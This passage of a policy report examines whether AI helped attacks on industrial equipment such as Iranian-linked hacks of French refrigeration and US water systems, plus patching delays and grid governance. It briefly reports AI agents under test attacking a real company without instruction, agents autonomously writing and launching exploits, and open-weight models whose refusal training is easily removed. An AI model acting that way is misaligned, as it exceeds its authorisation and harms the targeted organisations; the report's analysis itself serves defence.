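C4 blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The same servers had carried out reconnaissance of industrial equipment using the unit's known methods, and investigators found traces of Farsi on them. The attackers had used a scanning service the unit favours, and the unit's propaganda outlet publicised the attack on 13 October. No single clue is conclusive, but together they make a reasonable case. Iran routinely denies such operations, as Martin (2026) noted in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*.

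C4's report does not mention AI. In early November, experts cited in The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) saw no evidence that AI was involved. In Business Standard's *European supermarket fridges hit by cyberattacks again*, Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace said the attackers had not needed a zero-day. They had entered through internet-facing controllers running software its makers no longer updated.

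The suspicion that AI was involved arose later and concerns the group more than the French attack itself. *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (IntelFusions, 2026), published on 20 November, reported that the security company Recorded Future had found AI tools in the infrastructure of a group that probably belongs to Shahid Kaveh. Recorded Future had not independently tied that infrastructure to the French attack. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) brought the finding to a wider audience on 2 December. The next day, the Israeli news site ynet reported that researchers had seen possible links between the group's tools and servers running Claude, but that nobody had proved Claude was used in the attacks.

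Ynet also described an experiment by Claroty, an Israeli company that protects industrial systems. Using AI, its researchers reproduced in 28 minutes an investigation of industrial refrigeration that had taken about six months. However, the researchers already knew what a correct result looked like, and an attacker who can log in with a default password has little need for six months of research. The experiment shows that AI could have helped attackers, but not that it did.

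A second wave of attacks in early November hit businesses in at least 11 European countries and three sites run by France's national blood service. Blood-bank staff limited the harm by moving some of the blood to other storage, and a technician in Athens regained control of a butcher's refrigeration unit after two hours, in time to save the meat. British companies took vulnerable units off the open internet while specialists worked in secret on a fix, according to *UK finds fix for fridge and freezer vulnerability after European hacks* (2026).

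Refrigerators are a poor model for a grid because a wrong setting is enough to spoil a shop's food, while a wrong command at one substation usually doesn't cut off any customers. The hydro plants are a closer comparison, and the same attackers achieved much less there.

### What the same attackers did without AI

Attackers can break into water systems through exposed devices alone. In November 2023 the Iran-linked group Shahid Kaveh, using the name CyberAv3ngers, broke into controllers at American water facilities and put political messages on their screens. Many of the devices had default passwords, according to Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh*.

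The attacks in the summer of 2026 were larger and went beyond the 30 or more facilities hit within two days in Minnesota. By early August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions, according to Greig. Some of the attacks lowered water pressure or flooded facilities, according to a Persian-language article on HeadTopics, but a news aggregator is a weak source for such details.

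An ordinary script can try the same password on thousands of addresses in an afternoon, so the number of sites hit, even thirty in two days, is a bad guide to whether AI was involved. C4 dates Shahid Kaveh's scripts for finding, entering and controlling equipment from Siemens, Schneider Electric and Rockwell to June 2024 at the latest. At least one group therefore already had the ability that the Siemens advisory describes, although AI may now be making it available to people who had no such scripts.

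AI may have played some part even then. In October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that Iranian hackers had used to study industrial equipment and develop attack code. Nobody has published a measure of how much AI helped them.

The unit's attacks put slogans on screens in 2023 and caused fires in 2026. Better tools are one possible reason for the change. Another is the war between Iran and the United States, which began in February 2026 and gave the unit new motives to do damage. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, told Axios that he saw a change in both what Iranian hackers can do and their willingness to do it. Victims can't easily tell which of these made an attack more harmful.

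### Agents in ordinary intrusions

The clearest cases of AI agents carrying out attacks by themselves involve websites and office networks. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's security analysts found a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. The server held a system of AI agents that compared popular web applications before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had repaired, wrote an attack and launched it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole sequence with no human involved. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, not utilities.

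On 13 November, the FBI warned about a free program called ARTEX. The FBI listed energy among the industries that attackers had targeted with it since August, but that doesn't show that anyone reached industrial controls. Recorded Future counted 2,978 servers running ARTEX, twice as many as a month earlier, though some may belong to security testers, for whom such tools are made. In July 2026, AI agents that were being tested attacked a real company without anyone telling them to.

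Google found that these tools tend to sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that help defenders catch them. This fits the laboratory results, in which newer models improved at almost everything except evasion. Poor stealth is a serious handicap for attackers who need to stay hidden in a utility for months, but it matters little to someone who wants to flood a pumping station immediately.

### More attempts, few physical effects

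| Incident | Physical effect | AI's part | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Blackouts of up to six hours | None | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Blackout of about an hour | None | Part of the malware failed |
| Volt Typhoon | None known | None reported | The group has not used its access to disrupt supply |
| Poland, December 2025 | Damaged controllers, no loss of supply | None reported at the energy sites | Farms kept generating, and security software blocked a wiper |
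| Monterrey, January 2026 | None | Established | A password |
| US water systems, summer 2026 | Some local disruption | None reported | Each system serves a limited area |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | None reported | Asserted by US agencies | The attackers were still preparing |
| French refrigeration and hydro plants, October 2026 | Spoiled food, fires, moderate effects on hydro equipment | Suspected | Faults stayed at each site |

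The two cases with the strongest evidence of AI use had no reported physical effect. The attacks that did have physical effects relied on specialists with months to prepare, or on devices that their owners had left open to the internet. None of the AI-linked cases is known to have interrupted electricity supplies, which favours the sceptics on blackouts.

The evidence also supports the view that disruption will become more frequent. In Monterrey, a person with no apparent industrial knowledge got as far as the login page of an industrial platform, and the US agencies believe that AI is making attack scripts easier to write. The industrial research team of the Russian security company Kaspersky found an unprecedented number of publications about targeted attacks on industrial systems in the second quarter of 2026 (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2026). The number of publications reflects researchers'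 interest as well as attackers' activity, but the American and European incidents that followed suggest that the activity was real.

Lowering the skill needed for an attack matters more for water than for electricity. Most waterworks are small and separate, so an attacker who succeeds at only one in 50 still cuts off water to an area or floods it. On a grid, an attacker with the same success rate would probably open only a few scattered breakers, and customers might never notice.

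The record of attacks also lags behind the technology. The Monterrey attacker used models from the winter of 2025–26, months before any model finished AISI's easier company range. Attackers take time to adopt new tools, and investigators then take more time to find and describe attacks. The small number of known attacks as of December 2026 is therefore mostly evidence about the models of late 2025 and early 2026.

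### Why AI's part is hard to prove

Proof that an attacker used AI usually comes from the attacker's own files, which Gambit obtained in Mexico and Google obtained in the case of the open server, or from an AI company that finds the attacker among its customers, as OpenAI did in 2024. The style of the code can also suggest that a model wrote it, but this is weak evidence on its own because people copy and edit such code.

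Investigators find much less evidence on a refrigerator or a pump. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said in Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* that someone who logs into an exposed control panel leaves almost nothing behind, and that "a teenager and an intelligence service would look much the same". Two days after the French attack, the security specialist Ken Munro thought it could easily have been children "messing around", according to The Korea Times' *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility* (2026). Four weeks later France blamed the Revolutionary Guards. If the traces barely distinguish a teenager from an intelligence service, they will rarely show whether the attacker consulted a chatbot.

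The second wave was also hard to explain. Two pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility for it on channels that soon disappeared, and Cybernews could not verify their claims (*Russian hackers claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems*).

The lack of a proven case means less if proof rarely emerges. Suppose AI had helped in ten attacks that had physical effects. If proof emerged in one such case in 20, there would be a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten had been proven to involve AI. If it emerged in one in four, the chance would be about 6 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate, but for attacks through exposed panels it is probably closer to one in 20, so the lack of a proven case is weak evidence that AI played no part.

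Underreporting makes the record even thinner. An owner who doesn't know that a controller is connected to the internet may mistake an intrusion for a fault, and a company that restores service within an hour has little reason to publicise its weakness. Failed attempts are even less likely to become public, and the one in Monterrey is known only because the attacker's files were found.

People also have reasons to overstate AI's role. Mentioning AI draws attention to a warning and can make an owner's neglected passwords seem more forgivable. Attackers also make exaggerated claims, or their models generate them. After the makers of the web programming language PHP repaired two critical flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs that did not work appeared online, and defenders had to check each one. Those programs would count as AI use in any survey, although they gave attackers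 no new way to break in.

Proof of attackers' AI use may become harder to find. According to ynet, Recorded Future saw signs that the Iranian group uses software that connects to several AI models through one interface, so a ban by one company would do less to stop it. Help Net Security reports that criminals also resell access to stolen AI accounts. The AI company's records would then lead to the account's owner. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company has records of its use.

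### What would show real uplift

One dramatic attack would not prove uplift even if the attackers used a model, because they might have succeeded without AI. The most convincing single case would be one in which people with no industrial background deliberately caused a physical effect at a well-protected site, and recovered logs showed that the model had worked out what to change. The Monterrey attackers had no industrial background and logs were recovered, but they caused no physical effect, and the model never got far enough to need much knowledge of pumps.

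Success rates would be more informative than victim counts. If attackers try 1,000 utilities one year and reach the controls at ten, then try 10,000 the next year and reach the controls at 100, their success rate is still 1%. AI may have helped them make more attempts without making them more skilled. If they reached the controls at 500 instead, the rate would have risen to 5%, and either the attackers would have improved or the defences weakened. More utilities would be breached in both cases, but only a rising rate would suggest that AI was helping attackers get past a grid's defences. Nobody publishes these rates, mainly because nobody counts failed attempts.

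A change in targets would be another sign. Shahid Kaveh's known successes were mostly against equipment anyone could find online. Between August and October, infrastructure linked to the group also scanned or tried to break into firewalls in six Middle Eastern countries, according to IntelFusions. Such firewalls often stand between the internet and industrial networks. Regularly getting through them and disrupting the equipment behind them would go beyond what the group's earlier attacks required.

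Investigators could also compare one group's work before and after it adopted AI. French officials know something about the scripts Shahid Kaveh had in 2024, and Recorded Future is watching the group's newer tools. If those tools can handle unfamiliar equipment, or recover when a controller rejects a command, that would be good evidence that AI has made the group more capable. AI has mostly saved the group time writing code if the tools still do the same things to the same exposed devices.

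## Whether utilities can fix weaknesses before attackers use them

Most of the attackers who reached energy and water equipment in 2025 and 2026 came in through devices exposed to the internet, many with default passwords or outdated software. Whether AI makes such attacks more common depends partly on how quickly attackers gain the ability to exploit a weakness compared with how quickly utilities install a fix on equipment in the field. For a newly published flaw in common software, attackers can now gain that ability within hours, while utilities usually take months to install the fix. This doesn't necessarily lead to an outage, because the attacker still has to reach the device.

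### How soon attackers get the newest capabilities

Companies can restrict their best closed models to approved defenders, but open-weight models with similar cyber abilities follow within months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, the stronger one, GLM-5.2, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

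Lee and Barry (2026) published their estimate for the research group Epoch AI in October, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The estimate uses an index that combines several cyber benchmarks, so it does not show that open models have fallen further behind since July. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

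Haigh also uses AISI's figures to predict that open-weight models will match the two Astra models during 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put its open-weight equivalent between March and June 2027. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By October open models had nearly done so, with the newer GLM-5.3 scoring 160 on Epoch's index, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. The best closed models had reached 171 by then.

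The safeguards on closed models do not carry over to open-weight models, because a company cannot monitor or withdraw copies that people run privately. Before releasing a model, the company can still train it to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

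Open models are also cheap. According to AISI, a long attempt at one of its ranges costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weaker of the two Chinese models. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

Utilities can also benefit from open-weight models. They can run one inside their own networks without sending relay settings to an outside company, and no supplier can suddenly switch it off, as happened to Anthropic's defence partners in June.

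### From a published fix to a working attack

Once a fix is published, utilities have less time to act, because skilled readers can use the fix to find the flaw. Developing an attack this way once took days or weeks, and few people could do it. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent security fixes for Firefox and 21 for the core of Windows, and the model built eight working attacks from each set. For Windows, the first demonstration took 31 minutes and the slowest complete attack took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

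Anthropic's results became public in June. By late October, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, had reported a similar result with an open-weight model, GLM-5.3. The model built attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, using fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the same approach failed against Chrome, and that phones and router firmware have similar delays in delivering fixes.

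Real attackers have also exploited flaws within a day of their disclosure. Digital Today reported two such cases from Google's *M-Trends 2026*, one about 20 hours after disclosure and the other less than 10 hours after. Both flaws were in tools for software developers.

The browser results may not apply to protective relays, because nobody has published a comparable test on the built-in software of substation equipment. The Windows results matter more to a utility, because many control-room computers run Windows. Attackers also don't need to move quickly when their victims are slow to install patches. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, a trade body's summary of the NCSC's annual review, notes that even state-linked intruders often used flaws for which a patch already existed.

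### One patch on its way to a substation

Suppose a supplier discovers a flaw in a controller that a utility uses in its substations.

1. The supplier writes a patch and checks that it works on each version of the controller still in support. AI can speed up this step.
2. The utility has to learn that it owns the device. That is harder than it sounds, because contractors may have installed it years ago and the records may be wrong. In a 2025 survey by SANS, which trains security staff, only 17.5 per cent of respondents reported monitoring that covered their remote sites, according to Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025*. Most substations are remote sites.
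3. Engineers test the patch on a spare controller, connected to the same kinds of equipment as the real one. They need to know that it will still open a breaker on time.
4. The patch waits for a planned outage. SANS describes this as the practice of mature industrial operators, who choose maintenance periods according to the risk to operations.
5. Someone installs the patch, often by driving to the site, and checks the controller before it goes back into service.

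Published figures measure how often companies patch, not how long one patch takes to complete these steps. The security company TXOne surveyed 150 senior executives for its 2024 report and found that 85 per cent of organisations did not patch OT regularly and most installed patches quarterly or less often, according to SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns*. Almost 60 per cent waited for scheduled downtime, according to SC Media, and executives blamed staff shortages, fear of disruption and a lack of vendor support or testing. TXOne sells protection for equipment that owners cannot patch, and its survey was not limited to utilities. Still, the results are consistent with the engineering constraints, and "months" is a fair summary.

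Some equipment will never get a patch. In a 2026 survey by the security company Bridewell, 77 per cent of utilities reported attacks in the past year that involved outdated software or unavailable patches on old equipment, according to TechRound. That figure counts each utility once, however much obsolete equipment it has. The share of equipment that can no longer be patched is unknown.

By a rough calculation, if a supplier supports a controller for 10 years and utilities keep it for 15, a third of an evenly aged fleet is out of support. If they keep it for 20 years, half is. The share may soon grow. Leo Simonovich, who runs industrial cyber security at the equipment maker Siemens Energy, expects suppliers to respond to the large number of flaws found by AI by dropping support for older versions. Writing in POWER, Simonovich predicted a "glut of unsupported software and firmware".

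### Hours against months

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of faster attackers. A utility needs 15 days to learn that it owns a vulnerable controller and 30 days to test the patch. It has a planned outage every 180 days, so a tested patch waits an average of 90 days for the next one. Installation takes less than a day. Attackers used to need 60 days to turn a published patch into an attack, and now they need six hours.

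| | Days to find the device | Days to test | Average wait for an outage (days) | Attackers need | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 15 | 30 | 90 | 60 days | 75 |
| With AI attackers | 15 | 30 | 90 | 6 hours | 135 |
| Faster records and tests | 1 | 10 | 90 | 6 hours | 101 |
| Outages twice as often | 15 | 30 | 45 | 6 hours | 90 |
| Both improvements | 1 | 10 | 45 | 6 hours | 56 |

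The attackers have become 240 times faster, but the period of exposure has not quite doubled. Cutting their time further, from six hours to six minutes, would lengthen the exposure by less than a quarter of a day. The utility can shorten the exposure only by reducing its own delays. AI can help with records and testing, but the largest delay in the example is the wait for an outage, which depends on crews, spare capacity and the weather.

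The example starts when the supplier publishes a patch. If attackers find the flaw first, the exposure also includes the time the supplier takes to discover and repair it. If that takes another 90 days, the exposure in the second row would be 225 days.

The number of patches is also growing. Microsoft released nearly 1,000 fixes in September 2026, 121 of them for critical flaws, according to The Stack's *The smallest Patch Tuesday of the rest of your life*. Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update, so a utility does not have to install each one separately, but engineers have more to test when an update changes more software.

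### Money and staff

In most US states, a public commission approves the prices that a privately owned utility may charge. The utility has to show that a cost was reasonable before its customers pay for it, and a full review often takes most of a year. If many new flaws force it to spend more in the meantime, the money usually comes out of its profits. The standard pricing formula also lets a utility earn a return on equipment it buys but not on wages, so it has more reason to replace an old controller than to hire someone to maintain it. Locally owned utilities usually answer to a city council or an elected board, whose members have to justify higher bills to local residents.

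Small utilities also have fewer customers to share the cost. A security engineer who costs $150,000 a year adds 15 cents to each customer's annual bill at a utility with a million customers, and $30 at one with 5,000.

Many small utilities have no such engineer. Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, told McDonnell in March that some rural utilities serving military bases have "one person working on IT". According to SC Media, John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, described a water utility with 900 employees in the same position. Watters thought these utilities needed money, shared monitoring tools and regional help more than another official warning.

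Suppose a small electricity utility has 40 substations with three vulnerable devices in each, and updating a device takes half a day, including the drive. Patching every device once would take 60 working days. Doing so four times a year would take 240 days, about one person's working year, with no time left for testing or other work.

Larger organisations have trouble too. In Siemens Energy's *Overexposed and underprepared*, a survey of 1,702 security practitioners in energy and manufacturing, 62 per cent of organisations had fewer than ten people working on OT security. Only 39 per cent of respondents thought their organisation had the expertise it needed. The typical security budget was between $6 million and $25 million, so the survey probably missed most utilities with a single IT worker.

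### When the fix causes the outage

Installing updates quickly has its own risks. Siemens Energy notes that in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and cost the largest American companies an estimated $5.4 billion.

Senator Mark Warner, the incoming chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, blamed the outages of November 2026 on organisations installing many patches at once without enough time to test them. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that Anne Neuberger, a former White House security adviser, suspected the same cause. VandeHei and Allen reported that rushed patching was the likely cause of most of the failures.

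The explanations given for the three best-known outages do not support this. According to PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment*, Microsoft traced its outage to a bug it had introduced in July, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights after replacing a router, and Chase blamed a software bug. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reported that Microsoft denied any connection with AI or cyber security. In WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*, Warner also made an exception for the FAA, saying that physical work on fibre-optic lines caused its outage.

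Chase's explanation of a software bug doesn't rule out a rushed repair, since a company might prefer not to admit to one. But a bug from July is unlikely to have come from a rushed repair in November. The strongest evidence of a rushed repair comes from a fourth outage, in an internal communications network at the NSA. The director of national intelligence said publicly that the agency had been patching a flaw that researchers had found with a lot of help from AI. The November outages are therefore weaker evidence of widespread disruption from hurried repairs than the headlines suggested. Warner's forecast of more such outages is still reasonable, since the number of urgent patches keeps rising.

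How fast a utility should patch depends on how exposed the device is. Suppose an untested patch has a 1 per cent chance of stopping a process, and a month of testing cuts that to 0.1 per cent. If attackers have a 0.1 per cent chance of disrupting the unpatched device during that month, testing first is clearly better, with a total risk of about 0.2 per cent. If the device is on the open internet and that chance is 5 per cent, testing first is about five times as risky as installing the patch immediately. Haigh's advice to patch within hours makes sense for the device on the open internet but could do harm on the less exposed one.

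### What helps when patching cannot keep up

Taking the second device off the internet first would be better still, because the utility could then test the patch without rushing. Disconnection also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, so it remains useful as models improve. Help Net Security reports that Haigh advises organisations to replace or disconnect any internet-facing system they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken into it. The main drawback is inconvenience, since a contractor who used to adjust a pump from home will have to drive there or log in through a protected connection.

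Separating networks limits how far an intruder can get from a device that must stay connected. Firewalls between office and control systems, and between substations, can stop an intruder with a stolen office password from reaching every breaker. Simonovich also recommends whitelisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs. These barriers need testing because small errors can open them, as happened with a misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy range. Such errors have had many more years to build up in a utility's network than in a test range.

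Separation also helps against intruders who don't exploit a flaw. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual report began in one of four ways, two of which were phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Patching a controller does little to prevent either.

If an intruder gets through anyway, operating equipment by hand can keep a blackout short, as it did in Ukraine in 2015. Manual operation requires people who know the equipment and can reach it. If each visit takes 90 minutes, including travel, a utility with six crews needs 15 hours to visit 60 substations, while one with twelve crews needs 7.5 hours. A utility that has cut its field staff because it can operate everything remotely has lost some of this protection, probably without recording the cut as a security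 decision.

Spare parts matter most for equipment with long delivery times, especially large transformers. Spare controllers are much cheaper and would have helped the Polish wind and solar farms whose controllers attackers damaged. But a replacement of the same model has the same flaw, so staff have to block the route the attacker used before they install it. They also need a clean copy of the controller's settings, stored where an intruder cannot alter it.

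Restoration goes faster when people have practised it. A backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete, and practice can reveal this before a blackout. Practice matters especially for a small utility that cannot patch quickly, because a few days of exercises a year cost far less than a full-time security team.

### Measuring who is ahead

Surveys cannot show whether utilities are keeping ahead of attackers. Siemens Energy found that organisations took seven months on average to recover from an attack on OT. In SANS's 2025 survey, nearly one incident in five took more than a month to remediate. If both figures described the same incidents, the slowest fifth would have taken more than two and a half years on average. The surveys must have covered different people or defined recovery differently. Their results also differ on detection. Respondents to SANS detected 49 per cent of incidents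 within a day, while 62 per cent of the attacks in the Siemens Energy survey took more than a month to detect. Siemens Energy sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in gloomier results. SANS may attract respondents who take security more seriously than most.

Utilities could measure how long they take to install patches by recording the date on which a supplier published each patch and the date on which they installed it on each device. The delay for the slowest tenth of devices would be more informative than the median, because attackers can choose which devices to target. If a utility patches 95 per cent of its controllers within a week and never patches the rest, its median delay is a week or less, but the remaining controllers stay vulnerable indefinitely. Utilities should also report how many devices no longer receive patches, and how many of those an intruder could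 reach from the office network.

Researchers could repeat the Firefox and Windows tests on industrial equipment and record how long open-weight models take to develop attacks. They could publish the times but would have to withhold the attacks. Whenever an attacker exploited a known flaw in such equipment, investigators could also report how old the relevant patch was. If that age fell from years to days, utilities would be falling behind attackers even if they were patching faster than before.

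The number of controllers visible on the internet may be the most useful figure to track in the near future. Outsiders can count them without a utility's cooperation, and each one removed from the internet leaves one fewer device that remote attackers can reach directly, whatever AI model they use. If the number fell quickly before mid-2027 and utilities restored power faster in drills, they could keep the power on even if attackers used weaknesses before utilities fixed them.

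## Why power systems and cyber defence are harder to govern than an AI product

A utility can take its own controllers off the internet, but it can't make its neighbours, its suppliers or the power stations on its lines do the same. This is a large part of the case for treating the electricity supply and cyber defence as macro-level risk domains. A regulator can go to the company that made a dangerous AI model, but for a dangerous grid it has to deal with hundreds of organisations, none of which can make the grid safe alone.

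### One model and one grid

Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal show how far this contrast holds.

| | Mythos Preview | The Spanish and Portuguese grid |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Anthropic | Two national grid operators, plus many generators, distribution companies and regulators |
| What can anyone test before use? | The whole model, as often as testers can afford, though not every use of it | Parts, settings and simulations, but not a real collapse and restart |
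| What can anyone withdraw? | The whole model, as long as its weights stay private | One power station or line at a time |
| Who bears the harm? | Mainly the victims of people who misuse it | Mainly customers |
| How fast can it change? | A stronger version followed within weeks | Operating practice quickly, equipment over years |

Anthropic could decide by itself to keep Mythos Preview from the public, as CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes. Responsibility for the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 is much harder to assign. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, describes three large losses of generation within 20 seconds, in a cascade driven by high voltage. Four seconds later, the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. The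 panel found no single root cause and assigned no liability.

The companies involved in Spain's 2025 blackout blame each other. Generators say the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, already knew about the voltage problems, while Red Eléctrica blames power stations for failing to help control voltage, according to Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre nous expedients sancionadors a 35 empreses per l'apagada*. In April 2026 the CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator, opened nearly 100 proceedings. González (2026) reported in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout* that the CNMC had chosen to "lump everyone together" because conclusive evidence of liability was hard to find. It classed only three cases as very serious, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). More than 19 months after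 the blackout, its first proposed fines are for minor infringements and are capped at €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026).

### No one owns the whole

American law divides oversight of the grid between federal, state and local governments. The Federal Power Act of 1935 limited federal authority to matters that the states did not regulate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission now oversees the reliability of most large power stations and high-voltage lines, including their cyber security. State and local bodies oversee the distribution networks, where most outages happen, and decide whether a region has enough power stations. Even within a state, the public utility commission mainly supervises investor-owned utilities, not municipal ones or cooperatives.

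The mandatory federal cyber rules generally apply to lines of at least 100 kilovolts and power stations of roughly 75 MW or more. They cover about 10 to 20 per cent of grid assets, according to the Idaho National Laboratory's *Navigating U.S. Standards and Regulation for Digital Energy Systems* (2026), though that estimate dates from 2014 and the laboratory found no newer public one. The estimate counts a major transmission line the same as a small local one, and the rules cover a much larger share of the power. But the rules exempt the routers and leased circuits that carry data between protected sites. The small Massachusetts utility where Volt Typhoon spent more than 300 days was below the threshold.

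Divided oversight may do less harm than this suggests, because the strictest rules apply to the equipment most likely to cause a regional blackout. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation per day. NERC also enforces its standards in Canada and part of Mexico, according to congressional testimony by the head of its information-sharing centre (Ball, 2025). If one town's distribution network fails, the damage usually stays in that town, and local officials may understand the network better than federal officials do.

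That defence is weaker against someone who attacks many small systems at once. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned about a coordinated attack on scattered systems that each fell below the threshold for the full standards. FERC lacked the information to know whether its threshold was adequate against such an attack. FERC has since extended some requirements to less critical parts of the bulk power system, but not to distribution.

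Cyber defence has a similar gap. CISA is the national coordinator in a cyber emergency, but CSIS points out that it lacks clear authority to direct other agencies and private owners mostly do not have to cooperate with the government. The gap may widen if the main responsibilities for infrastructure security move to the states, which Humphreys (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure*, expects would replace a national system with a variety of local ones.

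The European Union has tried to set common rules for the cyber security of cross-border electricity flows through the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366* (2024), which applies directly in every member state. According to ENTSO-E (2025), the regulation can cover distribution companies, power producers and even operators of car-charging points, as well as the high-voltage grid, if an attack on them would have a large enough effect.

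Europe has narrowed the legal gap between high-voltage lines and local networks, but some gaps between countries remain. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's broader cyber security law for critical infrastructure, takes effect only through national laws, and just six of the 27 member states had passed one by January 2025, three months after the deadline. In July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court for being more than 20 months late, The Record reported.

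### The weakest connected party

Utilities share power lines, suppliers and contractors, so carelessness at one organisation can lead to a breach at another. In Massachusetts, intruders got in through a firewall that an outside contractor was responsible for patching.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) models how such connections affect a company's willingness to pay for protection. In the simplest version, two identical companies each decide whether to invest in protection. A company loses L if it is breached, whether once or twice. An unprotected company has a chance p of a direct breach, and investing removes that chance. A company whose neighbour is unprotected also has a chance q of a breach through that neighbour, which its own investment does nothing to prevent.

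If the neighbour invests, protection saves the company an average of pL, so it is worth buying for anything less than that. If the neighbour does not invest, protection helps only when no breach comes through the neighbour. The chance of that is 1 − q, so the most the company should pay falls to p(1 − q)L.

Suppose a breach costs $100 million, p is 10 per cent and q is 20 per cent. A company should pay up to $10 million for protection if its neighbour invests, but only up to $8 million if its neighbour does not. The table shows one company's average total cost, including losses from breaches, when protection costs $9 million.

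| | Neighbour invests | Neighbour does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Company invests | $9 million | $29 million |
| Company does not invest | $10 million | $28 million |

The company saves $1 million by doing whatever its neighbour does. Once both invest in security, or both neglect it, neither has a reason to change course alone, even though mutual neglect costs each of them $19 million more. A fine of slightly over $1 million for neglect would make investing cheaper whatever the neighbour did, so both would invest and neither would pay the fine.

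The effect can be much stronger with more companies. Kunreuther and Heal also modelled a computer network in which any infected machine can infect all the others. In that version, the chance that an unprotected company infects another (q) cannot be larger than the chance that it is infected directly (p), because it has to be infected first. If both are 10 per cent and a breach still costs $100 million, a company with one unprotected neighbour should pay up to $9 million for protection. With ten such neighbours, the limit is about $3.5 million, and with 50 it is only about $50,000, because at least one of them will almost certainly infect the company even if it protects itself.

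The number of neighbours hardly matters in their airline version, where the threat is a bomb in a bag that passes from one airline to another and can explode only once. A gang that can attack only one utility at a time is more like this case, while a worm that spreads through shared software is more like the network version.

The model probably exaggerates the problem for utilities, because it assumes that a company cannot protect itself from its neighbours. Kunreuther and Heal note an exception in their own example, the Israeli airline El Al, which at the time screened bags arriving from other airlines. A utility can similarly treat every outside connection as hostile, which lowers q without anyone else's cooperation.

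Companies also differ in size and influence. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the model to unequal companies and worked out when a change by some can lead the rest to follow. A few large utilities might have this effect by refusing to buy from careless suppliers. In the simulation by Lee and colleagues, securing only the 20 largest plants nearly defeated the less capable attackers. A grid's safety therefore depends more on the weakest member with a trusted connection to something important than on the weakest member overall.

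### Customers bear most of the loss

In the two-company example, L includes only the company's own losses. Suppose a breach also cost its customers $1 billion. Preventing a 10 per cent chance of a breach would then be worth $110 million to the company and its customers, but the company would still pay no more than $10 million. Even if all companies invested as much as their own interests justified, they would spend too little on security.

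A blackout can cost society much more than it costs the utility. If a utility earns $5 a day for each person it serves, including what shops and factories pay, a day-long blackout costs it that $5 per person, plus repairs. At the rate implied by van der Merwe's scenario, the same blackout costs society about $143 per person, nearly 30 times the lost revenue.

Spanish rules required conventional power stations to help control voltage as instructed at least 75 per cent of the time. ENTSO-E found that some had not complied and that this had no economic consequence for them. The 2025 blackout cost Portuguese companies about €2 billion, according to an industry association cited in Diário de Notícias' *Regulador espanhol culpa Red Eléctrica pelo apagão de 2025*. Red Eléctrica could be fined at most €60 million, or 3 per cent of that amount.

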